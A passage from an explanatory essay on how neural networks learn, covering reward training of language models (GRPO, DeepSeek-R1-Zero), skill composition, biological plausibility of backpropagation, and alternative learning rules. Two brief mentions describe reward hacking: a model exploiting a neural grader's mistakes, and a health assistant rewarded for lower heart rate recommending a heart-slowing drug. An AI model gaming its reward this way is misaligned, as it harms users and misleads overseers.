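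In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said more bluntly that language models mimic people, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He added that they have no goal, so nothing makes one output better than another. Patel objected that a model does guess the next token and then learn from its error. Sutton replied that the next token is only what the model should say, and that a real prediction would be about how the world responds.

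Patel had a point about training. A laboratory notebook records what happened after each step, so a model that learns to predict the text learns something about consequences, though only for the steps that somebody chose to take and write down. Sutton's complaint is stronger for a model in use. Even if a user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights don't change.

### Raising the probability of what works

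Developers already use one form of reinforcement learning on language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This method requires an answer key but no demonstrations of how to reach the answers.

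The arithmetic is close to that of ordinary training. In the first section, a network gave three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a label for the second produced errors of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. With rewards, the network isn't given the right answer and has to guess. Suppose it samples 16 answers from these probabilities and gets the first 11 times, the second 3 times and the third twice. Only the three draws of the second answer earn a reward.

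GRPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 3/16, or about 0.19, so each correct attempt scores 2.08 and each wrong one −0.48. The computer then calculates the errors as if each attempt had been the target and multiplies them by that attempt's score. Averaged over the 16 attempts, the errors are 0.33, −0.39 and 0.06, which have the same signs as the errors from the label and are about half as large. Backpropagation carries these errors from the reward down through the layers in the same way as errors from a label.

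The method fails when no attempt succeeds, because all 16 attempts then have the same reward, every score is zero, and the network learns nothing about the answer. A group of 16 will include at least one success 97% of the time if the model is right one time in five, but less than 2% of the time if it is right one time in a thousand. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 tokens at random, would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries. This is why developers apply reward training to models that have already learned to predict text.

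### DeepSeek's experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested how much rewards alone could improve such a model. Training started from a base model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

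The result was a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. The model also reasoned at much greater length and increasingly went back to check its work, often after writing "wait". Nobody had given it examples of this during the reward training. Part of the improvement came late, after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

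The rewards contained very little information. At one bit for each right-or-wrong verdict, they came to about 5.3 million bits, less than half as much as the labels in ImageNet. At LeCun's upper limit of 16 bits a token, the pre-training text contained up to 40 million times as much information as the rewards. So the model must have learned nearly all its mathematics earlier. DeepSeek similarly explains that the pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for the rewards to select and improve. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning from them.

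Needing so many attempts is a serious problem outside mathematics and programming. At one attempt a minute, 5.3 million attempts would take ten years. Running copies in parallel would shorten this, but Silver and Sutton acknowledged that a drug trial can't be finished overnight and suggested that such delays might slow AI's self-improvement.

Good rewards are also harder to find elsewhere. Silver and Sutton wanted "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. But a measurement can be a poor substitute for the real goal. They suggested that a health assistant could learn partly from the user's resting heart rate, but one rewarded only for lowering it might recommend a drug that slows the heart. They proposed using feedback from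 users to correct the reward over time. DeepSeek was more cautious. It avoided using another neural network to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because R1-Zero might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, and it left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they were too hard to check.

### Whether rewards add anything

Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They measured how many problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. With one try, the reward-trained models were well ahead of the base models they came from. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every test. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

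A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of tries and problem B on 2%. Reward training raises its success on A to 80% but lowers it on B to zero. With one try at each problem, the trained model solves 40% of them on average and the base model 3.5%. With 128 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will never solve B.

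Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. For 24 of 25 hard questions, the researchers found valid reasoning in at least one of the base model's rare successes. The base model was also fairly likely to write the solutions that the reward-trained model produced. By contrast, a model that learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its own base model at every number of tries. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton's argument, because here imitation added abilities and reward did not. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned partly from rewards.

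How much this matters depends on whether something can check the answers. If a proof checker can pick out one good proof among 128 attempts, a model that succeeds once is nearly as useful as one that succeeds every time. A person who asks for medical advice gets one answer and can't tell whether it is correct. Yue and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and they left open whether a model given much longer reward training would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a June 2026 paper, takes the opposite side in its title.

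### Combining old skills

The best evidence that rewards can add something comes from tests of whether a model learns to combine skills it already has. In the Countdown game, a player has to reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 20, (2 + 3) × 4 works. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Princeton, 2025) reports that reward-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They still had trouble with operations nested deeply on the right, as in 20 − (3 × (5 − 2)).

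*Composition-RL* (2026) tested this by joining ordinary mathematics problems into chains. Some models practised only on single problems, and others also practised on chains of two. On chains of three, which neither group had practised, the extra training raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are average accuracies, so they don't directly address the point made by Yue and colleagues, since a base model given hundreds of tries might also have solved many of the longer chains.

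Researchers disagree about what a model needs to know before rewards can teach it to combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that learning the separate skills first was enough. A small Llama model that learned them and was then rewarded for combining them scored 37% on a test of new kinds of problems. Training directly on worked examples of the combined task gave better results on familiar problems but worse results on new ones.

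*Select and Improve* (2026) used rewards to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had already seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially, while those that had seen only the separate problems didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which rewards did teach a model to combine its skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites one such result, in which a model learned to apply one text-editing function to the output of another, but still describes the role of rewards as poorly understood.

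The arithmetic of the 16 attempts suggests a possible explanation. A model can be rewarded for combining two skills only if it sometimes combines them by chance. A model with broad pre-training may do so occasionally, and rewards can then make it do so regularly, but a model that has only seen the skills separately may never combine them, leaving nothing to reward. If this is right, what rewards can add depends heavily on pre-training.

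### Starting without human text

Patel suggested to Sutton, as a compromise, that a model could be pre-trained on text until it sometimes succeeds, and then learn from experience. R1-Zero is an example. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. He argued that researchers become attached to the knowledge, and their systems are then outperformed by methods that learn from experience and computation. He calls this "the bitter lesson", after his 2019 essay.

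His strongest example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than the earlier program AlphaGo. But in Go the rules are known exactly, the computer can play millions of games, and every game ends in a win or a loss. Silver and Sutton conceded that such systems had never carried over to open-ended real-world problems.

Silver now plans to try it without the human starting point. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Researchers at the largest laboratories are less convinced this is necessary, and The Decoder notes that many still think language models can go a long way.

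Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is less strict about this. His co-founder and former student Khurram Javed said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk at first, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. A language model's weights don't adapt like this once its training ends.

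Patel also asked Sutton how a learner could absorb everything it needs from so small a reward. Sutton answered that the reward is only a small part of the signal. An agent also learns a model of what its actions lead to by acting and observing the results, and this draws on everything it senses. His answer addresses the shortage of bits by relying on prediction, as LeCun does. They still differ in that Sutton wants the agent to predict the consequences of its own actions, while LeCun also wants it to learn by watching video.

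Sutton also criticises the learning rule. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that will work on new ones. When he launched Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. His remedies are still additions to backpropagation. In the design behind the company, described in the abstract of his talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), every weight has its own step size, which the system learns as it goes. He told Sequoia that this would protect old knowledge from being overwritten, because most weights would barely move. His other proposal, continual backprop, works "exactly like backprop" but keeps adding new units with random weights, and uses backpropagation to find out which of them are useful.

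## Whether the brain does anything like backpropagation

Sutton would change almost everything around backpropagation but keep it as the learning rule, whereas Hinton doubted in 2017 and 2022 that the brain uses it at all. Francis Crick made the sceptical case in *Nature* in 1989. According to *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026), many scientists have believed ever since that backpropagation is fundamentally incompatible with the biology of the brain.

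Nobody thinks the brain runs backpropagation exactly as a computer does. The open question is whether each neuron gets its own signal about how its activity affects the error, as the hidden unit in the first section's two-weight network got the figure of 6. Neuroscientists call working out these signals credit assignment. The main alternative is a broadcast signal, such as dopamine released to many neurons at once. A broadcast can support learning, but inefficiently, because neurons that reduced the error get the same signal as neurons that increased it.

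### Feedback connections of the right strength

The backward pass in the two-weight network reused the second weight, 3. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of an axon, and axons normally carry signals in one direction. Crick thought it very unlikely that error information travels rapidly back along them. A brain could send errors through a separate set of connections, but these would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and it isn't obvious how information about the strength of one synapse could reach another somewhere else. This is called the weight transport problem. In the Forward-Forward paper, Hinton added that the connections running back from a higher visual area to a lower one form loops through several layers of cells in both areas. If they carried errors, he would expect them to mirror the forward connections.

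In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published a simple reply called feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights. Suppose the feedback weight in the example is 1 instead of 3. The hidden unit then gets a signal of 2 × 1 = 2 instead of 6, and the first weight's gradient comes out as 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 12. The second weight's gradient is still 2, because it needs no feedback. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.46 and 2.98, and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.52. Backpropagation also reduced the loss in one step, but by more, to 0.80.

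A random feedback weight could just as easily be −1. The first weight then moves the wrong way, to 0.54, and the loss rises to about 2.46. Feedback alignment still learns eventually because this wrong move affects the second weight. The error changes the hidden unit's activity in proportion to minus the error times the feedback weight, and the second weight then changes in proportion to minus the error times that activity. Multiplying the two gives the error squared times the feedback weight. The error squared is always positive, so this effect pushes the second weight towards the sign of the feedback weight, whatever the sign of the error.

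In the example, the output climbs to about 6.1 over 13 steps while the second weight falls faster and faster. After 40 steps the second weight has fallen to 0.21 and the output is 1.03, close to the target of 1. In larger networks, the forward weights similarly shift until the random feedback roughly agrees with the feedback that backpropagation would have sent, which is enough for the network to learn, as it was in physics-aware training.

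The brain might also learn the right feedback weights. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) point out that any initial difference between a forward connection and its feedback partner dies away if learning always changes both by the same amount and both slowly decay. For example, weights of 3 and −1 start 4 apart. If each loses 5% of its value at every update, they are less than 0.2 apart after 60 updates.

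Another method, described by Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, uses the random noise in neurons. A neuron's noise travels up through its forward synapse and comes back through the error pathway, and the feedback synapse strengthens in proportion to how well the returning noise matches the original. A stronger forward synapse produces a closer match, so the feedback weight comes to reflect the forward one. To save computing time, the researchers didn't simulate this process in full and instead set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights. Even so, there are now several workable mechanisms, so weight transport is no longer a good reason to rule out something like backpropagation.

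### Sending an error without a separate error signal

Backpropagation uses two numbers for each hidden unit, its activity (1 in the example) and its error signal (6), but a neuron seems to have only one output, its spikes. Hinton wrote in the Forward-Forward paper that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex propagates error derivatives.

Hinton had already proposed a possible answer with Lillicrap, Santoro, Marris and Akerman in *Backpropagation and the brain*, a 2020 review. They suggested that feedback alters a neuron's ordinary activity, and that the resulting change in activity carries the error. Suppose the output unit in the example sends its activity back to the hidden unit through a weight of 3, at a hundredth of the strength of a forward signal. While the network is predicting, the output is 3 and the feedback adds 0.01 × 3 × 3 = 0.09 to the hidden activity. (This ignores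 the feedback's slight effect on the prediction itself.) When the correct answer sets the output to 1, the feedback adds only 0.03, so the hidden activity drops by 0.06. Multiplying that change by the input of 2 gives a weight change of −0.12, the same as backpropagation produced at a learning rate of 0.01.

A synapse would need to detect such a change, and O'Reilly has proposed a mechanism. Two enzymes in the receiving neuron respond to calcium and compete, with CaMKII strengthening the synapse and DAPK1 weakening it. If CaMKII follows recent activity closely and DAPK1 averages over a longer time, the balance between them depends on whether activity is rising or falling.

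Jang and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 on connected pairs of neurons outside the animal. They drove both neurons for a fifth of a second, changing the rate halfway through in some conditions, and repeated each pattern ten times. O'Reilly reports that the synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes a second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and showed no net change when it stayed at either rate. This is hard to explain with Hebbian learning, the traditional account in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection, because the neurons were most active together at a steady 50.

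The experiment is good evidence that a synapse can respond to a difference over time. It can't show that the living cortex supplies differences that represent errors, because the experimenters chose the firing rates. O'Reilly goes much further and concludes that only his theory sufficiently explains how the neocortex learns. But one of his three criteria is that a theory must approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, and he counts only backpropagation as meeting it. Anyone who thinks the brain has a different and better rule would reject that criterion.

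### Error neurons and bursts

The brain could instead use separate neurons to signal errors. In the best-known version of predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard published in 1999, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and error neurons send up whatever the prediction missed. Max and colleagues place the error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and the neurons that represent the world in a deeper layer. In support, they cite recordings from people, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond when what happens differs from what was expected.

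O'Reilly thinks the evidence counts against such theories. He cites reviews that found no significant sign of the strict separation between kinds of neuron that they require. He also points out that higher areas of the cortex contain plenty of information about the stimulus itself, which they should not if only errors travel upwards. Mismatch responses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a neuron could respond strongly to a surprise without that response helping to change synapses.

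Bursts are another way for one neuron to carry two signals. In a model that Payeur, Naud and colleagues published in 2021, a neuron fires in events, each either a single spike or a quick burst of several. The number of events carries the forward signal, and the share that are bursts carries the feedback. For example, feedback might raise the number of bursts from two to four a second while the neuron keeps producing ten events a second. Neurons further up would get the same forward signal, but the neuron's own synapses would strengthen because its share of bursts had risen above the usual level.

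### Doing both passes at once

In backpropagation, a computer finishes the forward pass before it starts the backward pass. Researchers after Crick asked how a brain could alternate between these two modes, since people keep seeing while they learn.

O'Reilly answers that the cortex does alternate, but very fast, and that its ordinary wiring produces the rhythm. The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, receives many weak connections from higher visual areas and a few very strong ones from lower areas. In his account, the weak connections produce a prediction in the pulvinar, and the strong ones fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, replacing the prediction with the actual input. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex one after the other, so every neuron there can compare them. The anatomy is well established, but the claim that the brain uses it for this purpose is still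 a hypothesis.

Other researchers avoid phases by having a single neuron handle both kinds of signal in different places. A pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, has some branches near its cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain. Signals from the senses tend to arrive near the cell body, and feedback at the far end of the apical dendrite. In *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), nearby inhibitory neurons learn to predict the feedback and cancel it. In the example, they would cancel the expected 0.09. If the right answer reduces the feedback to 0.03, the apical dendrite is left with −0.06, the same error as before, with no need to compare two moments. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) review such models in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* and argue that this separation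 lets a neuron do gradient descent using only local signals.

Clear evidence for separate error neurons is lacking. *Dendritic predictive coding* (2022) proposes that this is because dendrites do the subtraction, which would leave few such neurons to find.

But the cancellation has to be very accurate. When Max and colleagues simulated two dendritic models, both did badly once errors had to pass through more than two areas, and in at least one of them the cause was imperfect inhibition, which left false errors in the dendrites. Their own model, with separate error neurons, did about as well as backpropagation on the same small tasks, but its learning broke down when the error neurons varied slightly in their baseline activity, because that could turn a positive error into a negative one. The model also allowed error neurons to fire at negative rates, which real neurons can't do.

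### Learning from events that are over

The last objection, which Hinton considered especially serious, concerns time. Engineers train networks that have a memory using backpropagation through time. They treat each moment as a further layer, store the activity at every moment, and run the backward pass from the latest moment to the earliest. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second would require 15,000 stored states and a backward pass through all of them, which would cause the interruption Hinton complained of when he proposed Forward-Forward.

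One alternative to backpropagation calculates how much each weight influences each unit as the network runs, so it needs no backward pass. But it uses far too much memory, because a network with a thousand units and a million connections would need a billion running totals.

Synapses may have a less demanding way to learn. They can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record that they were recently active, and a later signal can turn the trace into a lasting change. O'Reilly describes evidence for traces lasting several seconds in the hippocampus, and for a similar mechanism in some output neurons of the cortex. But he thinks this fast learning is a special case that mainly helps output neurons read out what the slower system has learned.

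Max and colleagues use neurons whose firing reflects where their voltage is heading. A neuron's voltage lags behind its input. If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the voltage might have reached only 0.2 some time later, but it is still rising at a rate proportional to the remaining 0.8. A neuron whose firing depends on both the voltage and its rate of change can therefore fire as if the voltage had already reached 1. Changing the weight given to the rate of change controls how much lag remains, and this lag serves as a short-term memory. A model with six such neurons learned to detect whether two signals separated by a delay were the same, about as well as a small network trained by backpropagation through time.

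This objection has the least complete answer of the four. Remembering one signal across a short delay is much easier than learning from a ten-minute video, and the same researchers list learning over time in general networks among the problems they haven't solved.

### Settling on an answer before changing the weights

All these replies try to show how a brain could approximate backpropagation. Song and colleagues, a group mostly at Oxford, argue that the brain uses a different principle, which they call prospective configuration, and that the difference is an advantage. In their account, neurons first shift to the pattern of activity that would have given the right answer, and then the synapses change to make that pattern permanent.

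In the two-weight network, suppose the input is fixed at 2 and the output at its target of 1. The first weight predicts a hidden activity of 1, but the second weight would produce the target output only if the hidden activity were a third. If the activity is free to move, it settles at 0.4, where the sum of the squared mismatches is smallest. The weights then move a little towards 0.2 and 2.5, which would produce a hidden activity of 0.4 and an output of 1 from the input alone.

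Backpropagation and prospective configuration are closely related. When the hidden activity first begins to move, the push on it is −6, which is the value backpropagation gives with the sign reversed. Song and colleagues note that a predictive coding network follows backpropagation if it changes its weights right at the start, and prospective configuration if it waits until the activity has settled. Earlier researchers had treated the movement of the activity as a nuisance and tried to keep it small.

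The Oxford researchers illustrate the benefit with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. It should learn not to expect the sound while still expecting the smell.

Suppose one hidden unit connects the sight to both expectations, every weight is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one update, the two methods give:

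| | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from sight to hidden unit | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Weight from hidden unit to sound | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Weight from hidden unit to smell | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Sound expected next time (target 0) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Smell expected next time (target 1) | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation lowers the first weight, which the smell also depends on, without compensating for the effect on the smell. The smell drops by about 5 points for every 10 points of correction to the sound. With prospective configuration, it drops by about 1.6 points, because that method also strengthens the connection to the smell. However, prospective configuration corrects the sound more slowly at this learning rate.

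Song and colleagues tested the idea against results from earlier experiments. In one, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without any force, they had a single trial in which the force that had gone with blue came with a red background. This changed how they moved the next time the background was blue, although they hadn't just seen blue. A small network using prospective configuration reproduced this, because the familiar force reactivated the hidden unit that stood for the blue situation. Under backpropagation, the unit stayed inactive, so none of the weights leading from it could change.

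The other example comes from brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to pay off. From time to time the odds swapped. After failing to get a reward, people who switched to the other option had more activity in a region that tracks expected reward, as if the failure had raised their expectations of the other option. Prospective configuration reproduced this result in a small network, but backpropagation in the same network did not.

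These fits are suggestive but not strong evidence about the brain. The researchers chose networks of a few units with the structure of each task built in, though they report that larger, general networks gave the same result for the stick. They also compared prospective configuration with a very simple use of backpropagation. A network with memory, trained by backpropagation on many similar tasks, might also have inferred which situation it was in. Rafal Bogacz, who led the work, acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different* (2024) that there is "a big gap" between the abstract models and the known anatomy of the brain.

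### Recordings from neurons whose job is known

The best direct evidence on credit assignment comes from mice. Researchers normally can't tell whether a neuron is getting the right error signal, because they don't know how it contributes to the animal's behavior. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025; published in Nature in February 2026), Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this by setting that contribution themselves.

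The MIT team picked eight or ten neurons in the cortex of each of six mice and randomly divided each mouse's neurons into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. Over 14 days, the mice got better at reaching the target, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that rotated the pattern away from it.

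The researchers used a microscope to measure activity near each neuron's cell body and far up its apical dendrite. Because the two usually rise together, the researchers checked whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than the activity near the cell body would predict. When a mouse was getting closer to the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. The pattern reversed when the mouse was moving away, and this held in all six mice.

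A broadcast signal could not have produced this result, because it would have affected both groups in the same way. *Dendritic error backpropagation in deep cortical microcircuits* (2018) had predicted years earlier that an error signal would appear in these dendrites during learning, which makes the finding more convincing than if theorists had explained it only afterwards.

The signals were faint, however. A classifier using the dendritic differences across a group of neurons could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time, and could predict success from the two seconds before the outcome 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

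To test whether the signals mattered, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that quieten apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn properly. Mark Harnett, who led the team, said in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that this was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. But the light also made the neurons less active overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the teaching signals from everything else the dendrites do.

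The experiment is much better evidence for tailored signals than for backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues found that the dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas in ordinary backpropagation they should track the error itself. The result could also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target for its activity. Song and colleagues link prospective configuration to target propagation, so the recordings don't favour either side of that argument. They also don't show whether errors pass from one layer of the cortex to the next, which is the part of credit assignment that makes deep networks hard to train. The task was also unusual, because mice did not evolve to turn striped patterns using the activity of ten neurons.

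### Comparing finished networks with brain scans

Another approach is to train identical networks with different rules and check which ends up most like a brain. Leutenegger did this in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), using a small image network and brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. He trained copies of the network by backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. He left another copy untrained, with random weights.

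For each pair of pictures, he measured how differently a layer of the network responded to the two and how differently an area of the brain did. A network scores highly if the pairs that produce the most different responses in its layer also do so in the brain area, and a perfect match would score 1. He compared the first layer with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and a later layer with LOC, an area involved in recognising objects.

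| | V1 | LOC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Spike timing | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| One person's scans against the average of the others | 0.051 | 0.018 |

On these figures, the untrained network resembled V1 as closely as people's brains resembled each other, even though it could not recognise anything. This seems to be only weak evidence that early vision depends on the network's design and hardly at all on the learning rule. The scores are tiny, and a single number for each picture's brightness scored 0.054. The untrained network's advantage also disappeared when the pictures were the same size as those used in training.

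Later in the year, in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger largely withdrew the headline result and traced it to the way he had processed the scans. He had left in a response pattern common to all the pictures, so the comparison mostly measured how strongly the brain responded to each picture, which in V1 depends on contrast. Removing the pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When he instead used the networks' activity to predict the scans directly, the trained network was ahead in every version of the test, both in the original three people and in another eight. A simple measure of brightness and contrast still predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

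This is weak evidence for any view of the brain's learning rule. At LOC, where training did help, Leutenegger could not distinguish the trained networks from one another. Even if one had clearly done best, that would have been little evidence about the brain's rule, because different rules can produce similar features, and the features also depend on the training data.

### Why the answer may not matter for AI

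O'Reilly thinks the brain must do something like backpropagation, because backpropagation works so much better than any known alternative. Song and colleagues at Oxford think the brain probably does something else, because it learns so much better than backpropagation does. They point out that people need few exposures to learn something new, and that new learning disturbs little of what they already know. But people bring a lifetime of knowledge to a new task, and evolution shaped the structure of their brains, so their quick learning doesn't have to come from a better learning rule.

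For the same reason, finding out which learning rule the brain uses would change forecasts of AI only if that rule were known to be better for machines, and by 2023 Hinton suspected it was worse. If the brain turned out to approximate backpropagation, something else would have to explain how it learns from so few examples, and engineers would gain nothing by changing the rule. The mouse recordings can't show which rule is better, because nobody compared how much a mouse and a network trained by backpropagation learn from each trial of the same task.

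In simulations by Song and colleagues that compare learning rules directly, prospective configuration has the largest advantage when the weights have to change after every example, as they do in an animal. Training in a data centre avoids much of this problem by averaging over large batches. A practical drawback of prospective configuration is that the network has to settle before each change to the weights. Yuhang Song told the University of Oxford that simulating this on existing computers is slow, and that doing it quickly would take a new type of computer or dedicated hardware.

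## Whether another learning rule can match backpropagation on large problems

Regardless of how the brain learns, engineers have a reason to drop backpropagation only if another rule can train large networks at least as well. Hinton took part in two of the main tests, in 2018 and 2022, and in both backpropagation did far better on ImageNet's 1,000-class task. Some other rules have since almost closed the gap, mostly by following backpropagation's gradient more closely.

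### What a gradient costs

Suppose a network has a billion weights and a forward pass takes a hundredth of a second. Nudging the weights one at a time, the crude method from the first section, takes a billion forward passes for one round of changes, or about 116 days. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which takes about twice as long, so it finishes the same round in about three hundredths of a second.

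One shortcut is to nudge all the weights at once in random directions and estimate each weight's gradient from the resulting change in the loss. In the two-weight network, the true gradients were 12 and 2. If both weights go up, the loss changes at a rate of 12 + 2 = 14, so the estimate for both weights is 14. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the rate is 12 − 2 = 10, so the estimate is 10 for the first weight and −10 for the second, which moved the other way. The estimates average to 12 and 2 over the two trials, matching the true gradients. But in a single trial, the estimate for the second weight is either 14 or −10 instead of 2, because it includes the first weight's larger effect.

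In the large network, each weight's estimate includes the effects of all the others. These effects partly cancel because the directions are random, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of weights. If all the weights matter equally, the noise in each estimate is about 31,600 times as large as the gradient. Averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to the size of the gradient would take about a billion trials, as many passes as testing the weights one by one. Training can use noisier estimates, as stochastic gradient descent does, but it then needs many more, much smaller steps.

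Nudging the units' activities instead of the weights helps, because there are fewer units. Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, including Hinton, proved in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) that for a layer with *p* inputs and *q* units, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical noise) grows with *p* × *q* when nudging weights but only with *q* when nudging units. If each unit in the billion-weight network has 1,000 incoming weights, there are a million units, and the noise falls from 31,600 times the gradient to about 1,000 times. Giving each example in a batch its own random nudges averages away more of the noise. This is easy with activities, but nudging the weights separately for each example would give every example a different network, and the computer could no longer process the batch as one big multiplication. Hinton had described the same obstacle to fast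 weights.

This argument counts against any learning rule whose only feedback is a single number, the change in the loss. It doesn't apply to most of the serious alternatives, which send each unit its own error signal, or something similar, as backpropagation does.

### The 2018 test

By 2018 several biologically motivated rules worked on handwritten digits, but nobody had tried them on anything much harder. Bartunov, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues tested two families of these rules, feedback alignment and target propagation, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. Target propagation trains a second set of connections to run each layer roughly in reverse, so that the network can work back from the right answer to the activity each layer should have had.

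Some versions of feedback alignment and target propagation came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but both methods did much worse on ImageNet. On the same network, backpropagation misclassified 71.4% of the test images, feedback alignment 93.1%, and the versions of target propagation between 98.3% and 99.4%. Random guessing would misclassify 99.9%.

That is a poor score for backpropagation too, because Bartunov and colleagues had made the network more like a brain. Image networks normally use the same weights at every position, so a whisker detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Real neurons have no known way to keep their synapses identical, so they gave each position its own weights. With shared weights and backpropagation, the error was 63.9%.

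If there are only ten classes, target propagation works back from the right answer to give the layer below the output the same target for every picture of a dog. Some versions avoided this problem by using backpropagation for that one layer. Removing it made the results on CIFAR-10 much worse, and adding 512 extra outputs that carried other information about the picture recovered some of the lost accuracy. So the small amount of information in each label can hamper a learning rule, regardless of how many labelled examples there are.

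Bartunov and colleagues thought it premature to conclude that such rules could never work on ImageNet. Larger networks may need more careful settings, such as a separate learning rate for each layer, and researchers had spent years refining network designs for backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues had chosen designs to suit target propagation for the smaller tests, but for ImageNet they adapted an existing network. They couldn't run another rule, direct feedback alignment, on ImageNet because it connects the output directly to every hidden unit, and the extra connections didn't fit in the memory of a 16-gigabyte graphics chip.

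### Better feedback weights

Within months, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported a much better result with a small change to feedback alignment. Each feedback weight must have the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but the two don't have to be equal. In the previous section's example, this rule would allow the feedback weight of 1, which lowered the loss immediately, but not the −1, which raised it at first. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, reports that networks trained with sign-matched feedback came within a few percent of backpropagation on ImageNet.

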